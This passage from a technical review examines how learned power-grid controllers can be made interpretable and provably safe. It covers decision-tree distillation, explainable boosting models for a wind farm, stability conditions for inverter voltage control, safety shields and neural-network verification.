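where V(s) is the expected future reward in situation s if the teacher stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the controller first takes action a. If the worst action would cost 100 points in one situation and 1 point in another, VIPER draws the first a hundred times as often. A small tree cannot copy everything, so this weighting determines which behaviour it copies well.

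A decision tree that is small enough to read may be too small to perform well. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, copied a heat-pump controller into trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Their method adds tests only where the tree differs most from the original controller. With enough tests, these lopsided trees came closer to the original controller's reward than full trees of the same size. They assume, plausibly, that a tree with fewer tests is easier to interpret, but they did not check this with readers.

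### A tree that outperformed its teacher

In June 2026, Dmitruka and Freivalds applied distillation to a controller that relieves overloaded transmission lines by changing the grid's layout. Their simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, six generators and 11 loads. A single agent can choose among 219 switching actions every five minutes. The teacher is a neural network trained with PPO to keep the grid running and leave spare capacity on the lines.

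To collect examples, the researchers ran the teacher and kept only situations where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each situation, they drew three actions at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so the same situation could appear with conflicting actions. They fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to these examples. For comparison, they fitted a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees and has 190,628 nodes, far too many to read.

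On test situations, the tree chose the teacher's most likely action 78.3% of the time and one of the teacher's top three 99.9% of the time. The forest chose the most likely action only 63.3% of the time. Every controller then ran on 100 episodes not used in training, each lasting up to three weeks.

| Controller | Episodes reaching one week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Average survival (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
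| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 72 | 53 | 37 | 13.5 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 | 16.4 |
| Random forest | 85 | 72 | 59 | 16.4 |

The tree completed 22 more episodes than the network it was copying. With 100 episodes, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one teacher network on one small grid.

Dmitruka and Freivalds give several possible reasons why the tree did better than its teacher. The teacher had not finished learning and still chose partly at random. At the end of training, its choices were on average about as uncertain as a random pick among four actions, whereas the tree always gives the same answer to the same input. The tree also learned only from stressed situations, where decisions matter most. If randomness was the main handicap, the teacher might do just as well when it always takes its most likely action, but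 the test did not include that version. The only conventional method tested was leaving the grid alone, so the test doesn't show whether a utility should prefer the tree to optimisation.

The upper part of the tree is easy to read. It checks which busbar certain grid elements are connected to, then usually rearranges one of two substations. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. The 78.3% match is therefore less informative than it sounds, because a controller that always took that action might also match the teacher often.

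The tree and the teacher also relied on different information. By permutation importance, the teacher's most important input was the loading of one line, while the tree's was the busbar position of one element. Of the tree's 20 most important inputs by its own internal measure, 14 were busbar positions and only two were line loadings. Operators think about switching in terms of busbars, so they may find such a tree easier to audit. But the same busbar layout can occur with very different power flows, so rules based mainly on layout may give the wrong action.

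In one of the scenarios that Dmitruka and Freivalds plotted, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure. On a real grid, such an overload would reduce the safety margin, and it would not show up in the survival figures or the average reward.

An engineer who read this tree to learn how the original neural network works would be misled. The two used different inputs and chose different actions in more than a fifth of the test situations, and one kept the grid running much longer than the other. If readability is the reason for trusting the controller, the utility has to deploy the tree itself and test it as a new controller.

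Distillation can also hide the behaviour an engineer is looking for. On the strange winter day in the 2021 voltage experiment, every voltage was within limits before the agents acted. A filter like the one in this study, which kept only stressed situations, would have discarded that day, and the resulting tree might not have shown the behaviour at all. That would be welcome if the tree replaced the network, but dangerous if it was used only to explain the network.

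Dmitruka and Freivalds call their tree a candidate controller and not a certified one. They recommend adding hard limits on its actions, checks for equipment failures and a fallback for unfamiliar conditions. They did not formally verify the tree, although this should be easier for a small tree than for a neural network.

### Reading a wind farm's controller

The November 2026 study by Bruninx and colleagues, on a 370 MW offshore wind farm in Belgium, required more work from the people reading the model. When a farm produces more or less than scheduled, it pays or receives a price that depends on whether the deviation helped to balance the national grid. The final price for each quarter-hour is known only afterwards. The researchers trained a neural network to adjust the farm's output, using data from January 2022 to June 2023, and tested it in a simulator on data from the second half of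 2023.

They then copied the network into an explainable boosting machine, which calculates its output as

β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The z's are inputs, such as the latest price estimate. An engineer can plot each fᵢ as a curve and each fᵢⱼ, which depends on two inputs, as a heat map. For any decision, the engineer can see how many megawatts each term added or removed.

The full version had five curves and ten heat maps. With expert input, the researchers reduced these to one curve and six heat maps that they could justify. In a final version, they gave more weight to examples where following the teacher had earned more than following a simple price rule. That rule, often used in industry, cuts output when the price estimate is very low and raises it when the estimate is very high.

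| Controller | Cost (€ per MW per quarter-hour) | Reduction in cost | Fit to teacher (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | | |
| Price rule | 1.47 | 54% | |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% | 0.45 |
| Full readable model | 0.36 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Expert version | 0.63 | 80% | 0.57 |
| Expert version, weighted by value | 0.58 | 82% | 0.57 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 0.21 | 93% | |

R² is the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the copy reproduces. The weighted version cost about 8% less than the unweighted one, with the same R². As with the grid-switching tree, a copy's similarity to its teacher is a poor predictor of its performance.

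The researchers found a rule they did not want when they read the full model. If the farm had produced more than scheduled so far in the quarter-hour, the model raised its output further, and if it had produced less, the model lowered it. This makes sense while the farm is deliberately holding back power, because it continues the same strategy. But a deviation can also come from a wrong wind forecast, in which case the rule would push the farm further in the direction of the forecast error, whatever the grid needed. The researchers replaced the rule with a term that also accounts for the forecast error.

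The model and the neural network also cut output more sharply at prices between −€150 and −€200 per MWh than at even lower prices, although the researchers had expected the strongest response at the lowest prices. They then found that the final price was more likely to stay negative when the estimate was in that range. They suspect that other companies' controllers react only below that range, so the combined response is less likely to overshoot within it. An engineer who removed the unexpected curve without investigating it might have made the controller worse.

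The expert version cost more than the full model (0.63 against 0.36). The researchers call this extra cost the price of interpretability, but they removed many other terms along with the unwanted rule, so the increase can't be attributed to that rule alone. The readable version was still much cheaper to run than the industry's price rule. Bruninx and colleagues have not yet used it on the real wind farm.

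### Whether explanations help people find faults

The wind-farm study comes closest to showing that reading a controller can reveal a fault before it does harm, but it is weak evidence that an operator could do the same. The people who found the rule had designed the model and had as much time as they needed. They judged the rule undesirable by reasoning about it, and did not show that it harmed the grid in any simulation.

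Researchers have rarely tested whether their explanations help other people. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières examined, only 55 included a user study. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that studies should measure whether an explanation changes what people do, for example when they debug an agent, and not only ask them how good it seems.

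*ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to produce a different outcome. Non-experts were no better at identifying and correcting an agent's failures with these explanations than with simpler ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which counterfactual explanations increased false confidence. Grid engineers know far more about their system than these participants knew about the agent's task, so they might do better, but this needs to be tested separately.

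One study did involve grid operators. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions, a tool in transmission operator TenneT's control room. The tool proposes several ways to relieve overloads expected within the next 24 hours and shows the evidence for and against each, but the operator makes every decision. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part. They scored 90 out of 100 for completing the test tasks, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. The scores for usability (92) and workload (zero) came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they performed well.

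The study shows that operators could use the tool, but not that they would notice bad advice, because, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, the test included no case in which the AI gave a less suitable solution. GridOptions also shows the predicted effect of each option on the grid rather than explaining a learned policy. This may well be more useful to an operator than a list of important inputs. The approach works for plans made hours ahead, but no operator could review the settings of dozens of inverters every few seconds.

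The AI4REALNET project may lead to better tests. It has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios for AI in power grids and other networks, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's portal for research results. The project's protocols cover operators' trust and workload, and its simulations include cyberattacks and equipment failures.

None of this work shows a grid operator using an explanation to catch a learned controller's harmful action in advance. A direct test would be fairly simple to design. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) replaced an agent's decisions at ten points in each task to test whether the agent's explanations helped developers spot the abnormal ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to groups with and without explanations and compared how well the groups recognised the causes of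 failures. A grid study could combine the two methods by planting faults, such as the winter-day behaviour, in a controller and counting how many the operators in each group found. It should also count false alarms, since some odd behaviour is harmless.

Such a study should not rely on whether people can predict the controller's actions, because someone can correctly predict that an inverter will absorb reactive power without realising that it should not. *ReShap* (2026) asked participants to predict an agent's actions in Atari games using a readable version of its policy, and had them rate their trust separately.

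### Trees for several agents

The grid-switching and wind-farm studies each have a single agent. On a feeder with many inverters, each inverter would have its own tree, and the trees would have to work together. Milani and colleagues first applied VIPER to each agent separately, a method they call IVIPER. While IVIPER fits one agent's tree, neural networks control the other agents.

This causes two problems. First, each tree learns to work with skilled partners, but in use its partners are other flawed trees. Second, every small tree has to leave something out, and nothing stops them all from leaving out the same thing. Suppose two inverters can each respond to trouble at bus 1 or bus 2, and each tree has room for only one test. If trouble at bus 1 does slightly more harm, both trees will test bus 1 and neither will respond to bus 2.

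Milani and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated game where two defenders must cover two targets. Only one target is real, and an adversary tries to work out which. The IVIPER trees of both defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target. That left the other target uncovered and made the real one easier for the adversary to identify.

MAVIPER addresses the problem by fitting the trees together:

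1. Run all the trees together in the simulator, so that each one meets its partners' mistakes.
2. For each agent, give more weight to situations where its own choice matters most, averaged over what the others might do.
3. Add one level of tests to the first agent's tree, then one level to the next agent's, and so on in turn.
4. Before adding a level, predict what each agent's finished tree would do in every training situation. Discard the situations where too few of the agents would act correctly.
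5. When the trees are complete, return to step 1. At the end, keep the set of trees that performs best as a team.

Step 4 focuses each tree on situations where its partners are likely to do their part. In the game, the MAVIPER defenders usually divided the two targets between them. With trees of depth 4, they succeeded in an average of 77% of episodes against five types of adversary, compared with 33% for IVIPER and 89% for the original neural networks.

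Testing one tree at a time would have hidden much of this difference. When one defender used a depth-6 IVIPER tree and its partner was still a neural network, the team kept at least three-quarters of its original performance.

Growing the trees together takes a lot of computing time, so Chen, Milani and colleagues later developed a faster method, HYDRAVIPER. It gives all agents in a team the same training situations, weighted by how much is at stake for the whole team, and then fits each tree separately. It matched the performance of earlier methods in much less time, in games and in traffic-signal control.

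Neither method has an obvious way to scale to the largest voltage benchmark. Milani and colleagues tested their method on games with three or four agents. HYDRAVIPER has to find the worst joint action in each situation. With five possible settings per inverter, there are 15,625 joint actions for six inverters and about 4 × 10²⁶ for 38. HYDRAVIPER can divide the agents into smaller teams, but on a feeder this could miss how inverters in different teams affect one another.

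Even well-fitted trees can be harmful together when each looks reasonable alone. Suppose two inverters share the far-end bus of the two-bus line from the first section, and each follows this tree:

- above 1.05 p.u., absorb 0.3;
- below 1.04 p.u., absorb nothing;
- in between, keep the present setting.

With one inverter running, the midday voltage falls from 1.057 to 1.048 and stays there. With both running, it falls to 1.039, so both stop absorbing. The voltage then returns to 1.057, and the cycle starts again. An engineer who tested either tree alone on this line would have approved it.

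Reading the trees together quickly becomes impractical. Six trees with 16 leaves each have almost 17 million combinations of leaves, although many would never occur. If all the inverters share one policy, as in the 2021 benchmark, a single tree might describe that policy, but it would not show the combined effect of 38 inverters following it.

Comparing the trees can reveal some joint faults. Milani and colleagues noticed the duplicated effort in the defence game by plotting which inputs each tree used, though they were trying to explain a poor result they already had. The same plot would not expose the oscillating inverters, because both should use the voltage at their shared bus. To find that fault, engineers would have to run the two trees together or calculate their combined effect on the line.

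## The case for guarantees built into the controller

Engineers can calculate the combined effect of many controllers without inspecting how any of them work, provided they know how strongly each one can react. This supports a different argument for trust, that nobody needs to understand a controller if its behaviour is proven to stay within certain bounds. Some researchers restrict the form of the policy before training so that voltages are guaranteed to settle whatever it learns. Others check each action just before it reaches the grid, or analyse the trained neural network mathematically.

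### How steeply an inverter may react

Suppose voltages respond in proportion to reactive power, as in the two-bus formula:

v = Xq + c.

Here v lists the bus voltages and q the inverters' reactive power. The term c contains the effects of load and sunshine, which stay constant while the inverters adjust. X is the sensitivity matrix that feedback optimisation also uses. At every step, each inverter measures its own voltage and updates its setting by

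q ← q − u(v − 1),

where u is the learned function. If d is the deviation v − 1, one step turns d into d − Xu(d).

With a single inverter, a reactance x and a linear u of slope k, a deviation d becomes (1 − kx)d. It shrinks only if 1 − kx lies between −1 and 1, so k must be positive and below 2/x. If the slope is steeper, the correction overshoots by more than the original deviation.

Several inverters influence one another, so the proof follows a single number for the whole feeder, E = dᵀX⁻¹d, which is zero only when every voltage is nominal. One step changes E by

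−2 Σ uᵢdᵢ + uᵀXu.

The first term is negative if u is an increasing function that is zero at nominal voltage, because each inverter then pushes its own voltage toward nominal. The second term, the overshoot, is at most λmax Σ uᵢ², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of X and measures the strongest effect that any pattern of reactive power can have on the voltages. If the slope of u stays below 2/λmax, each uᵢ is smaller in size than (2/λmax)dᵢ, so λmax uᵢ² is smaller than 2uᵢdᵢ. The first term then always outweighs the overshoot, and E falls at every step until the voltages settle.

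For example, a feeder might have two inverters, one beyond the other, with a reactance of 0.1 on each stretch of line. Then X = [[0.1, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]], λmax is about 0.262 and the slope limit is about 7.6. The table shows how the far-end voltage changes after a disturbance that raises the nearer bus to 1.03 and the far one to 1.05.

| Step | Slope 7 | Slope 8 | Slope 7, true reactances 30% higher |
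|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 1.035 | 1.060 | 1.095 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 1.024 | 1.071 | 1.181 |

With slope 7, each swing is about 17% smaller than the last, and the voltage is 1.008 after ten steps. With slope 8, each swing is about 9% larger than the last. The last column shows the case where the engineer approved slope 7 using a model that understated the reactances. The true slope limit is about 5.9, so the approved controller is unstable. On a real feeder, the inverters would reach their capacity or disconnect before the voltage reached 1.181.

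The proof does not account for that capacity. Under this law, the inverters keep adjusting until every voltage they control is exactly 1.0. The inverter in the midday example from the first section lacks the capacity to do this, so it would stay at full absorption, which is steady but wasteful.

### Different control laws, different limits

The limit of 2/λmax applies to only one control law. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) use the law above in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* and prove that small deviations die out. The argument with E extends this result to large deviations within the linear model.

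An ordinary droop curve φ sets reactive power directly from the voltage, regardless of the previous setting. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* analyses this law. When all slopes are equal, the paper's condition allows only half as steep a response. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, use a third law, which moves the setting only a fraction ε of the way towards the curve at each step.

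| Control law | Condition for voltages to settle | In the two-inverter example |
|---|---|---|
| q ← q − u(v − 1) | u increases, with slope below 2/λmax | Slope below 7.6 |
| q ← φ(v) | φ decreases, with slope below 1/λmax in size | Slope below 3.8 |
| q ← q + ε(φ(v) − q) | φ never increases, and ε is below both 1 and 2/(1 + Lλmax)² | Any slope, but slope 8 needs ε below 0.21 |

L is the steepest slope of φ. *NEO-Grid* (2025) uses a condition like the one in the second row, with a small margin added.

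The need for stability severely limits how much the direct law can correct voltage. With equal slopes k and no deadband, the law leaves a share 1/(1 + kλ) of each voltage pattern's uncontrolled deviation, where λ is that pattern's eigenvalue. Stability requires kλ to stay below 1, so more than half of the deviation always remains.

Moving in small steps removes most of this restriction. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* compares the two approaches on a simulated Vermont feeder with 1,072 nodes and 30 solar inverters. A version that moved 5% of the way at each step stayed stable with slopes 25 times as steep, and it generally brought voltages closer to nominal. It settled in about 9 steps on average, compared with 389 for the direct law. At one second per step, 389 steps take more than six minutes, during which several clouds could pass. The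 direct law still met its stability condition, which does not limit settling time.

### Building the limit into a neural network

Cui and colleagues build the learned function from pieces of the form max(0, x), which machine-learning researchers call ReLUs. For voltages above nominal, the function is

u(d) = s₁ max(0, d) + s₂ max(0, d − b₂) + s₃ max(0, d − b₃) + …

Each piece is zero up to its breakpoint and then follows a straight line, so the slope of u at any point is the sum of the weights of the pieces that have started. For example, weights of 2, 5 and −3 with breakpoints at 0, 0.02 and 0.04 give slopes of 2, then 7, then 4. An inverter with these slopes reacts gently near nominal voltage, strongly between 1.02 and 1.04, and moderately beyond that.

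Training can change the weights and breakpoints, but the construction keeps every running sum between zero and the limit. A mirrored set of pieces handles low voltages. A poor reward or bad data can still make the controller perform poorly, but cannot make it break the slope condition. The finished network takes one voltage and outputs one number, so an engineer can plot it like a droop curve, though the proof does not depend on the plot.

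A single limit for all inverters is stricter than necessary. The proof also works with a separate limit for each inverter, as long as 2X⁻¹ minus the diagonal matrix of limits is positive definite. In the two-inverter example, the nearer inverter can have a slope of up to 11.7 if the farther one stays below 5.9. Cui and colleagues choose the set of limits that restricts training least.

They tested the method on a 33-bus feeder, with each inverter learning only from its own measurements. Without the slope restriction, the trained network made voltages oscillate widely. The average penalty for voltage deviation and control effort was 0.44 for the best straight line, 0.38 for a restricted network with one common limit, and 0.36 with separate limits. Most of the roughly 18% reduction from the first figure to the last came from replacing the straight line with a curve.

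The straight-line controller used the same training algorithm, so the comparison is a reasonable test of the curve's shape. It does not include a tuned IEEE droop curve or feedback optimisation. It also does not show how much the restriction reduces performance, because the only unrestricted network was unstable.

### Copying optimal power flow with a stable curve

Yuan and colleagues fit each inverter's curve to OPF solutions, as Matt and colleagues did in the second tuning method they tested, instead of training it by trial and error. To guarantee stability, they constrain the sums of the neural network's weights so that the curve never rises with voltage, and they keep its output within the inverter's capacity. Their proof therefore covers the capacity limit, which the 2021 proof did not.

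OPF solutions contain no voltages outside the limits, so the researchers add artificial examples. These train the curve to absorb as much as possible above the upper limit and inject as much as possible below the lower one.

They tested the curves on a 37-bus feeder with five solar inverters, using the full power-flow equations. Their condition required ε to be below 0.37. The settings converged with ε at 0.1 but not at 1. The next table shows how far each method's cost was above the OPF optimum.

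| What the cost counts | Learned curves | Droop control | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line loss only | 4.9% | 30.7% | 25.3% |
| Voltage and loss, equally weighted | 6.2% | 28.3% | 96.1% |
| Voltage deviation only | 63.9% | 200.2% | 420.7% |

The learned curves clearly outperformed droop control under every cost function, but the comparison favoured them because the researchers trained new curves for each cost function and left the droop curve unchanged. They also tested on randomly altered versions of the training data.

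The last row shows the weakness of the approach. The same local voltage can occur in many network conditions, each with its own best setting, but a single curve gives the same setting for all of them. When the cost counted only line loss, the voltages under the learned curves were stable, but the lowest settled slightly below its limit, although OPF had found settings that avoided this.

### Sharing measurements without losing the proof

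A curve based on local voltage cannot respond to trouble elsewhere, which is how droop control failed on the Danish feeder. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend the proof to inverters that receive voltages from other buses. Instead of requiring each inverter's curve to fall with its own voltage, they require

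Σ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0

for any two sets of voltages v and v′. One inverter may respond in the "wrong" direction to its own voltage if the others make up for it.

The controller satisfies this by design because it uses a neural network trained with an output g that is always a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the voltages. Each inverter's setting is minus the slope of g with respect to its own voltage. For example, g = (a/2)(d₁ + d₂)² gives both inverters the setting −a(d₁ + d₂). The nearer inverter now absorbs reactive power when the far-end voltage is high, even if its own voltage is slightly low.

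Yuan and colleagues tested the method on one day of data from the campus grid of the University of California, San Diego, simulated with 13 controllable solar plants. Compared with no control, curves based on local voltage reduced cost by 67.5%, and curves that used all 13 voltages reduced it by 70.6%. Optimal power flow (OPF) reduced it by 80.8%, so the cost with all 13 voltages was still 53% above the optimum. The researchers attribute this gap to the controllers' lack of data from the other buses and to the stability condition, which excluded some useful responses, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

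The 2025 proof also allows larger steps than the 2022 version. The oscillating droop curve described earlier settles if the inverter moves halfway towards its setting each time. For that curve, the 2022 condition would certify only steps below 0.24 of the way, and the 2025 condition only steps below 0.44. Neither covers the halfway step, even though it works, because the conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

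The theory does not account for the final step, which limits each setting to the inverter's capacity. This omission matters more when the inverters meet the condition jointly. If the second inverter in the example above is at its limit and cannot adjust its setting, it no longer compensates for the first, and the inequality can fail. The proof then no longer rules out oscillation, though oscillation may not occur.

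None of these results applies to the agents in the 2021 benchmark, whose networks do not restrict how the output responds to their regional readings.

### Curves that keep adapting

A curve fitted before deployment may not suit later conditions well. In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, Dong and Cui (2026) let each inverter adjust its own slope during operation. Their control law is q ← q − k(v − 1), where k is the slope. They prove that, in the linear model with constant load and sunshine, an inverter needs only its own voltage readings to calculate how its slope affects a feeder-wide objective.

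In the shortest version, the effect of a small increase in k on the cost is

−2d₀d₁ + μk,

where d₀ and d₁ are two successive deviations at that bus and μ sets the penalty on large slopes. If the voltage is still on the same side of nominal after a step, the product d₀d₁ is positive, which favours a steeper slope. If it has jumped to the other side, the product is negative and the slope comes down. The full method applies the same idea to longer series of readings.

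In a 30-day simulation of a 33-bus feeder with the full power-flow equations, voltage violations fell from 20.8 minutes a day with fixed slopes to 0.9 with adaptive ones, and the cost fell by 41%. The fixed slopes had become unsuitable as the load changed, so better fixed slopes might also achieve part of this gain.

Dong and Cui also prove a bound for changing load and sunshine. If these shift the voltages by at most w in total between steps, the deviations eventually stay below

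√(λmax/λmin) × w/(1 − ρ),

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of X and ρ is the factor by which deviations are certain to shrink at each step. For the two-inverter example with slope 7, this comes to about 15.6w. A shift of 0.005 p.u. per step gives a bound of 0.078, which is wider than the permitted 0.05. The real deviations would probably be smaller, but the proof alone does not keep this feeder within its limits.

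### How far the proofs depend on the grid model

Every limit so far contains X, so each proof depends on how accurately the engineer knows the feeder. This applies even to Dong and Cui's method, because although its learning rule uses no line data, the slopes must stay within a range that depends on X. Cui and colleagues assume that a utility can estimate X from smart-meter readings collected over time.

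X also changes when the feeder does. If the utility supplies the two-inverter feeder through a backup line that raises the reactance of the first stretch from 0.1 to 0.2, the slope limit falls from 7.6 to about 4.4. The limit also falls to about 4.4 if the backup line stays out of use but a customer at the far end installs a third inverter with the same curve. In either case, a controller with an approved slope of 7 would become unstable even though its settings had not changed.

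The Vermont study shows that a design at the edge of stability has little room for error. Making the slopes 10% steeper caused the voltages to oscillate until they exceeded the grid's physical limits. In the linear model, only the product of slope and sensitivity matters, so understating the sensitivities by 10% would have the same effect.

The linear approximation was a smaller problem on that feeder. Voltage errors were at most 0.005 p.u. with the usual linear model and 0.0031 p.u. with a more accurate version, and slopes designed with the two models performed almost identically. Even so, Yuan and colleagues note that proving voltages settle from every starting point in the linear model guarantees less under the true equations. The voltages are then guaranteed to settle only if they start close enough to their final values, and the researchers have not yet worked out how close.

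A safety margin is the obvious protection and may reduce performance only a little. In the two-inverter example, an engineer who allows for reactances up to 30% higher than modelled would choose a slope of 5.8. If the model is right, the system settles faster with this slope than with a slope of 7, because it overshoots less. The direct law has less room for a margin. On the Vermont feeder, stricter stability conditions led to larger voltage deviations.

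### Stable but harmful

A controller can satisfy a stability proof and still do the wrong thing. The third law in the table requires only that φ not rise with voltage. A constant φ meets this condition, so an inverter that always absorbs 0.8 is provably stable. On the evening feeder from the first section, where the voltage is 0.943 + 0.03q, this inverter would lower the voltage from 0.943 to 0.919 and hold it there.

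The strange winter-day behaviour of the 2021 agents is a milder case of the same problem. A flat or badly placed curve could also push voltages towards the lower limit when no action was needed. Cui and colleagues' control law would rule this out at an inverter's own bus, because it requires the inverter to do nothing at nominal voltage and to inject more whenever the voltage is low. This protection comes from the requirement that the inverter respond in the right direction, which the law imposes in addition to stability.

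Engineers can also seek a guarantee that a controller's cost is close to optimal. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the cost of any controller and compares a given controller's cost with it. If the controller's cost is 100 and the lower bound is 90, at most a tenth of the controller's cost is avoidable. The study certifies simple conventional controllers on 39-bus and 118-bus transmission grids after a large loss of load. Its model ignores line losses and holds voltages fixed, so it cannot assess voltage control.

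### Safety shields

A safety shield leaves the policy unrestricted and checks each action just before it takes effect. If the inverter in the midday example proposes to inject 0.5, the shield uses the feeder model to calculate that the voltage would be 1.072. It then makes the inverter absorb 0.233 instead, which brings the voltage to 1.05. However, if the line's true reactance is 0.02 instead of 0.03, the corrected action leaves the voltage at 1.053. And if the panels use the inverter's whole rating, no safe action is available.

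For the guarantee to last, every state the shield allows must also have an action that leads to another allowed state, whatever load or fault comes next. Checking only one step ahead does not establish that such an action will always exist.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a one-step shield on simulated transmission grids. A single agent can disconnect a line or do nothing. According to the appendix, the shield simulates the proposed action and cancels it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. In the main text, the fallback is instead a search for the nearest safe action.

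According to Malik, the shield enforces safety however good or bad the policy is. Tests with a forced line outage on a 14-substation grid, in episodes of up to 200 steps, do not support this claim.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Cancelled actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

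The shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy, but peak loading still averaged 14% above the limit. Cancelling an action does not help when an outage has already overloaded a line. In the two-level version, a policy chooses goals for the grid's layout and a lower level carries them out. The shield intervened only once in four episodes there, so that version's performance probably came mostly from the policy, but the outage test did not include this policy without the shield.

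Under normal conditions, the shield improved results with no visible downside. The learned policy survived 188 steps with the shield and 164 without it, and its reward rose by about a third. But random actions filtered by the shield lasted only 102 steps, so filtering could not make up for a bad policy.

On a larger grid with 118 buses, all four versions that Malik compared survived every step. Peak loading was 0.88 for the ordinary policy without a shield and 0.87 for the two-level policy with a shield. The comparison did not include a controller that always did nothing, which might also have survived. The preprint still contains a drafting note about missing figures, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

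Malik lists two obstacles to practical use. The shield needs a fast and reliable model of the real grid, and nobody has yet extended this design to several agents. On a feeder, a shield at one inverter would have to predict the voltage without data on the other inverters' next actions.

### Verifying a trained network

Formal verification proves a property of a finished neural network for every input in a given range, including inputs that no test has tried. Suppose a small network sets an inverter's reactive power y from solar output x, which ranges from 0 to 1:

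y = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x).

The engineer wants proof that this inverter never injects reactive power, so y must never exceed 0. A simple method finds the range of each part separately. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that y lies between −1 and 1, which doesn't rule out a positive y. A better method splits the input range at 0.5 and tracks how both parts depend on x. Below 0.5, y equals −x, and above 0.5, it equals x − 1. In both halves, y stays between −0.5 and 0, so it never exceeds 0.

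Large networks have far too many pieces to split by hand. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this procedure. The program calculates bounds for a region of inputs, discards the regions where the property holds, and divides the rest until it reaches an answer. According to the paper, many earlier methods worked only for systems with a particular structure or became too slow as systems grew.

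In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict optimal power flow solutions from the loads, because networks are much faster than solvers. They calculated the worst possible violation of every operating limit over a continuous range of loads, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Including these worst-case violations in the training objective reduced them substantially with little loss of accuracy.

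Such a certificate may still allow violations. If the worst case is inside the limits, the network is safe for every load in the range. Otherwise, the certificate shows how large a violation could be. A utility could then tighten the limits used in training by that amount, but the resulting settings would be less economical.

The choice of network also affects what the proof covers. Giraud and colleagues compare two designs. The first predicts generator settings and leaves a power-flow solver to calculate the voltages. The result balances supply and demand exactly, but the solver works by repeated approximation, which the efficient verification methods cannot handle. The second design predicts the voltage at every bus, so a verifier can check all limits directly. However, these voltages may correspond to slightly different loads from the real ones, and the researchers accept a mismatch of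 up to 1% across the system. Proving that the predicted voltages are within limits therefore does not quite prove that the grid's actual voltages will be.

These networks also make one prediction for the whole grid at a time, whereas a team of inverters acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next measurement of every other inverter. To certify such a team, a verifier would have to show that a quantity such as E falls at every step, for all the trained networks together and for every voltage in the range. That again requires a model of how reactive power affects voltage on the feeder.

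## Whether test results carry over to untested conditions

Supporters of better training judge a learned controller mainly by simulated tests, but supporters of fixed rules argue that a real feeder will eventually produce conditions nobody simulated. A stability proof settles part of this dispute, but only if the feeder is close enough to the engineer's model. Otherwise, the dispute depends on how well good test results predict performance when readings are noisy, devices fail, the wiring changes or someone feeds the controller false data.

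Good results sometimes carry over. *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Voltage Control* (2025) tests a learned controller in simulations that include power measurements from an operating distribution grid. The controller's cost was 9.77% lower than a linear rule's at the power level used in training, and it stayed lower at levels not used in training. However, the new power levels are a fairly mild change, because the feeder and sensors stayed the same.

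### Measuring robustness and resilience

In October 2025, Simin Li and colleagues, mostly at Beihang University in Beijing, published a much broader test, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It covers 18 tasks: six with robotic hands, six with drone swarms, three with road traffic, and three with the 33-bus, 141-bus and 322-bus voltage networks from the 2021 benchmark. The agents trained with MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO in which each agent has its own policy.

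The team gives each set of agents three scores. Each score is the expected total discounted reward, but the three differ in how episodes start and what conditions they run under.

| Score | Starting state | During the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Normal performance | Ordinary state s₀ | No disturbance |
| Robustness | Ordinary state s₀ | Disturbance u is present |
| Resilience | State sᵤ, in which the disturbance left the system | No disturbance |

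Robustness is E[Σ γᵗrₜ | s₀, u] and resilience is E[Σ γᵗrₜ | sᵤ], both averaged over the possible disturbances. If an inverter receives faulty readings for an hour, robustness measures how well the feeder performs during that hour, and resilience measures how well it performs afterwards.

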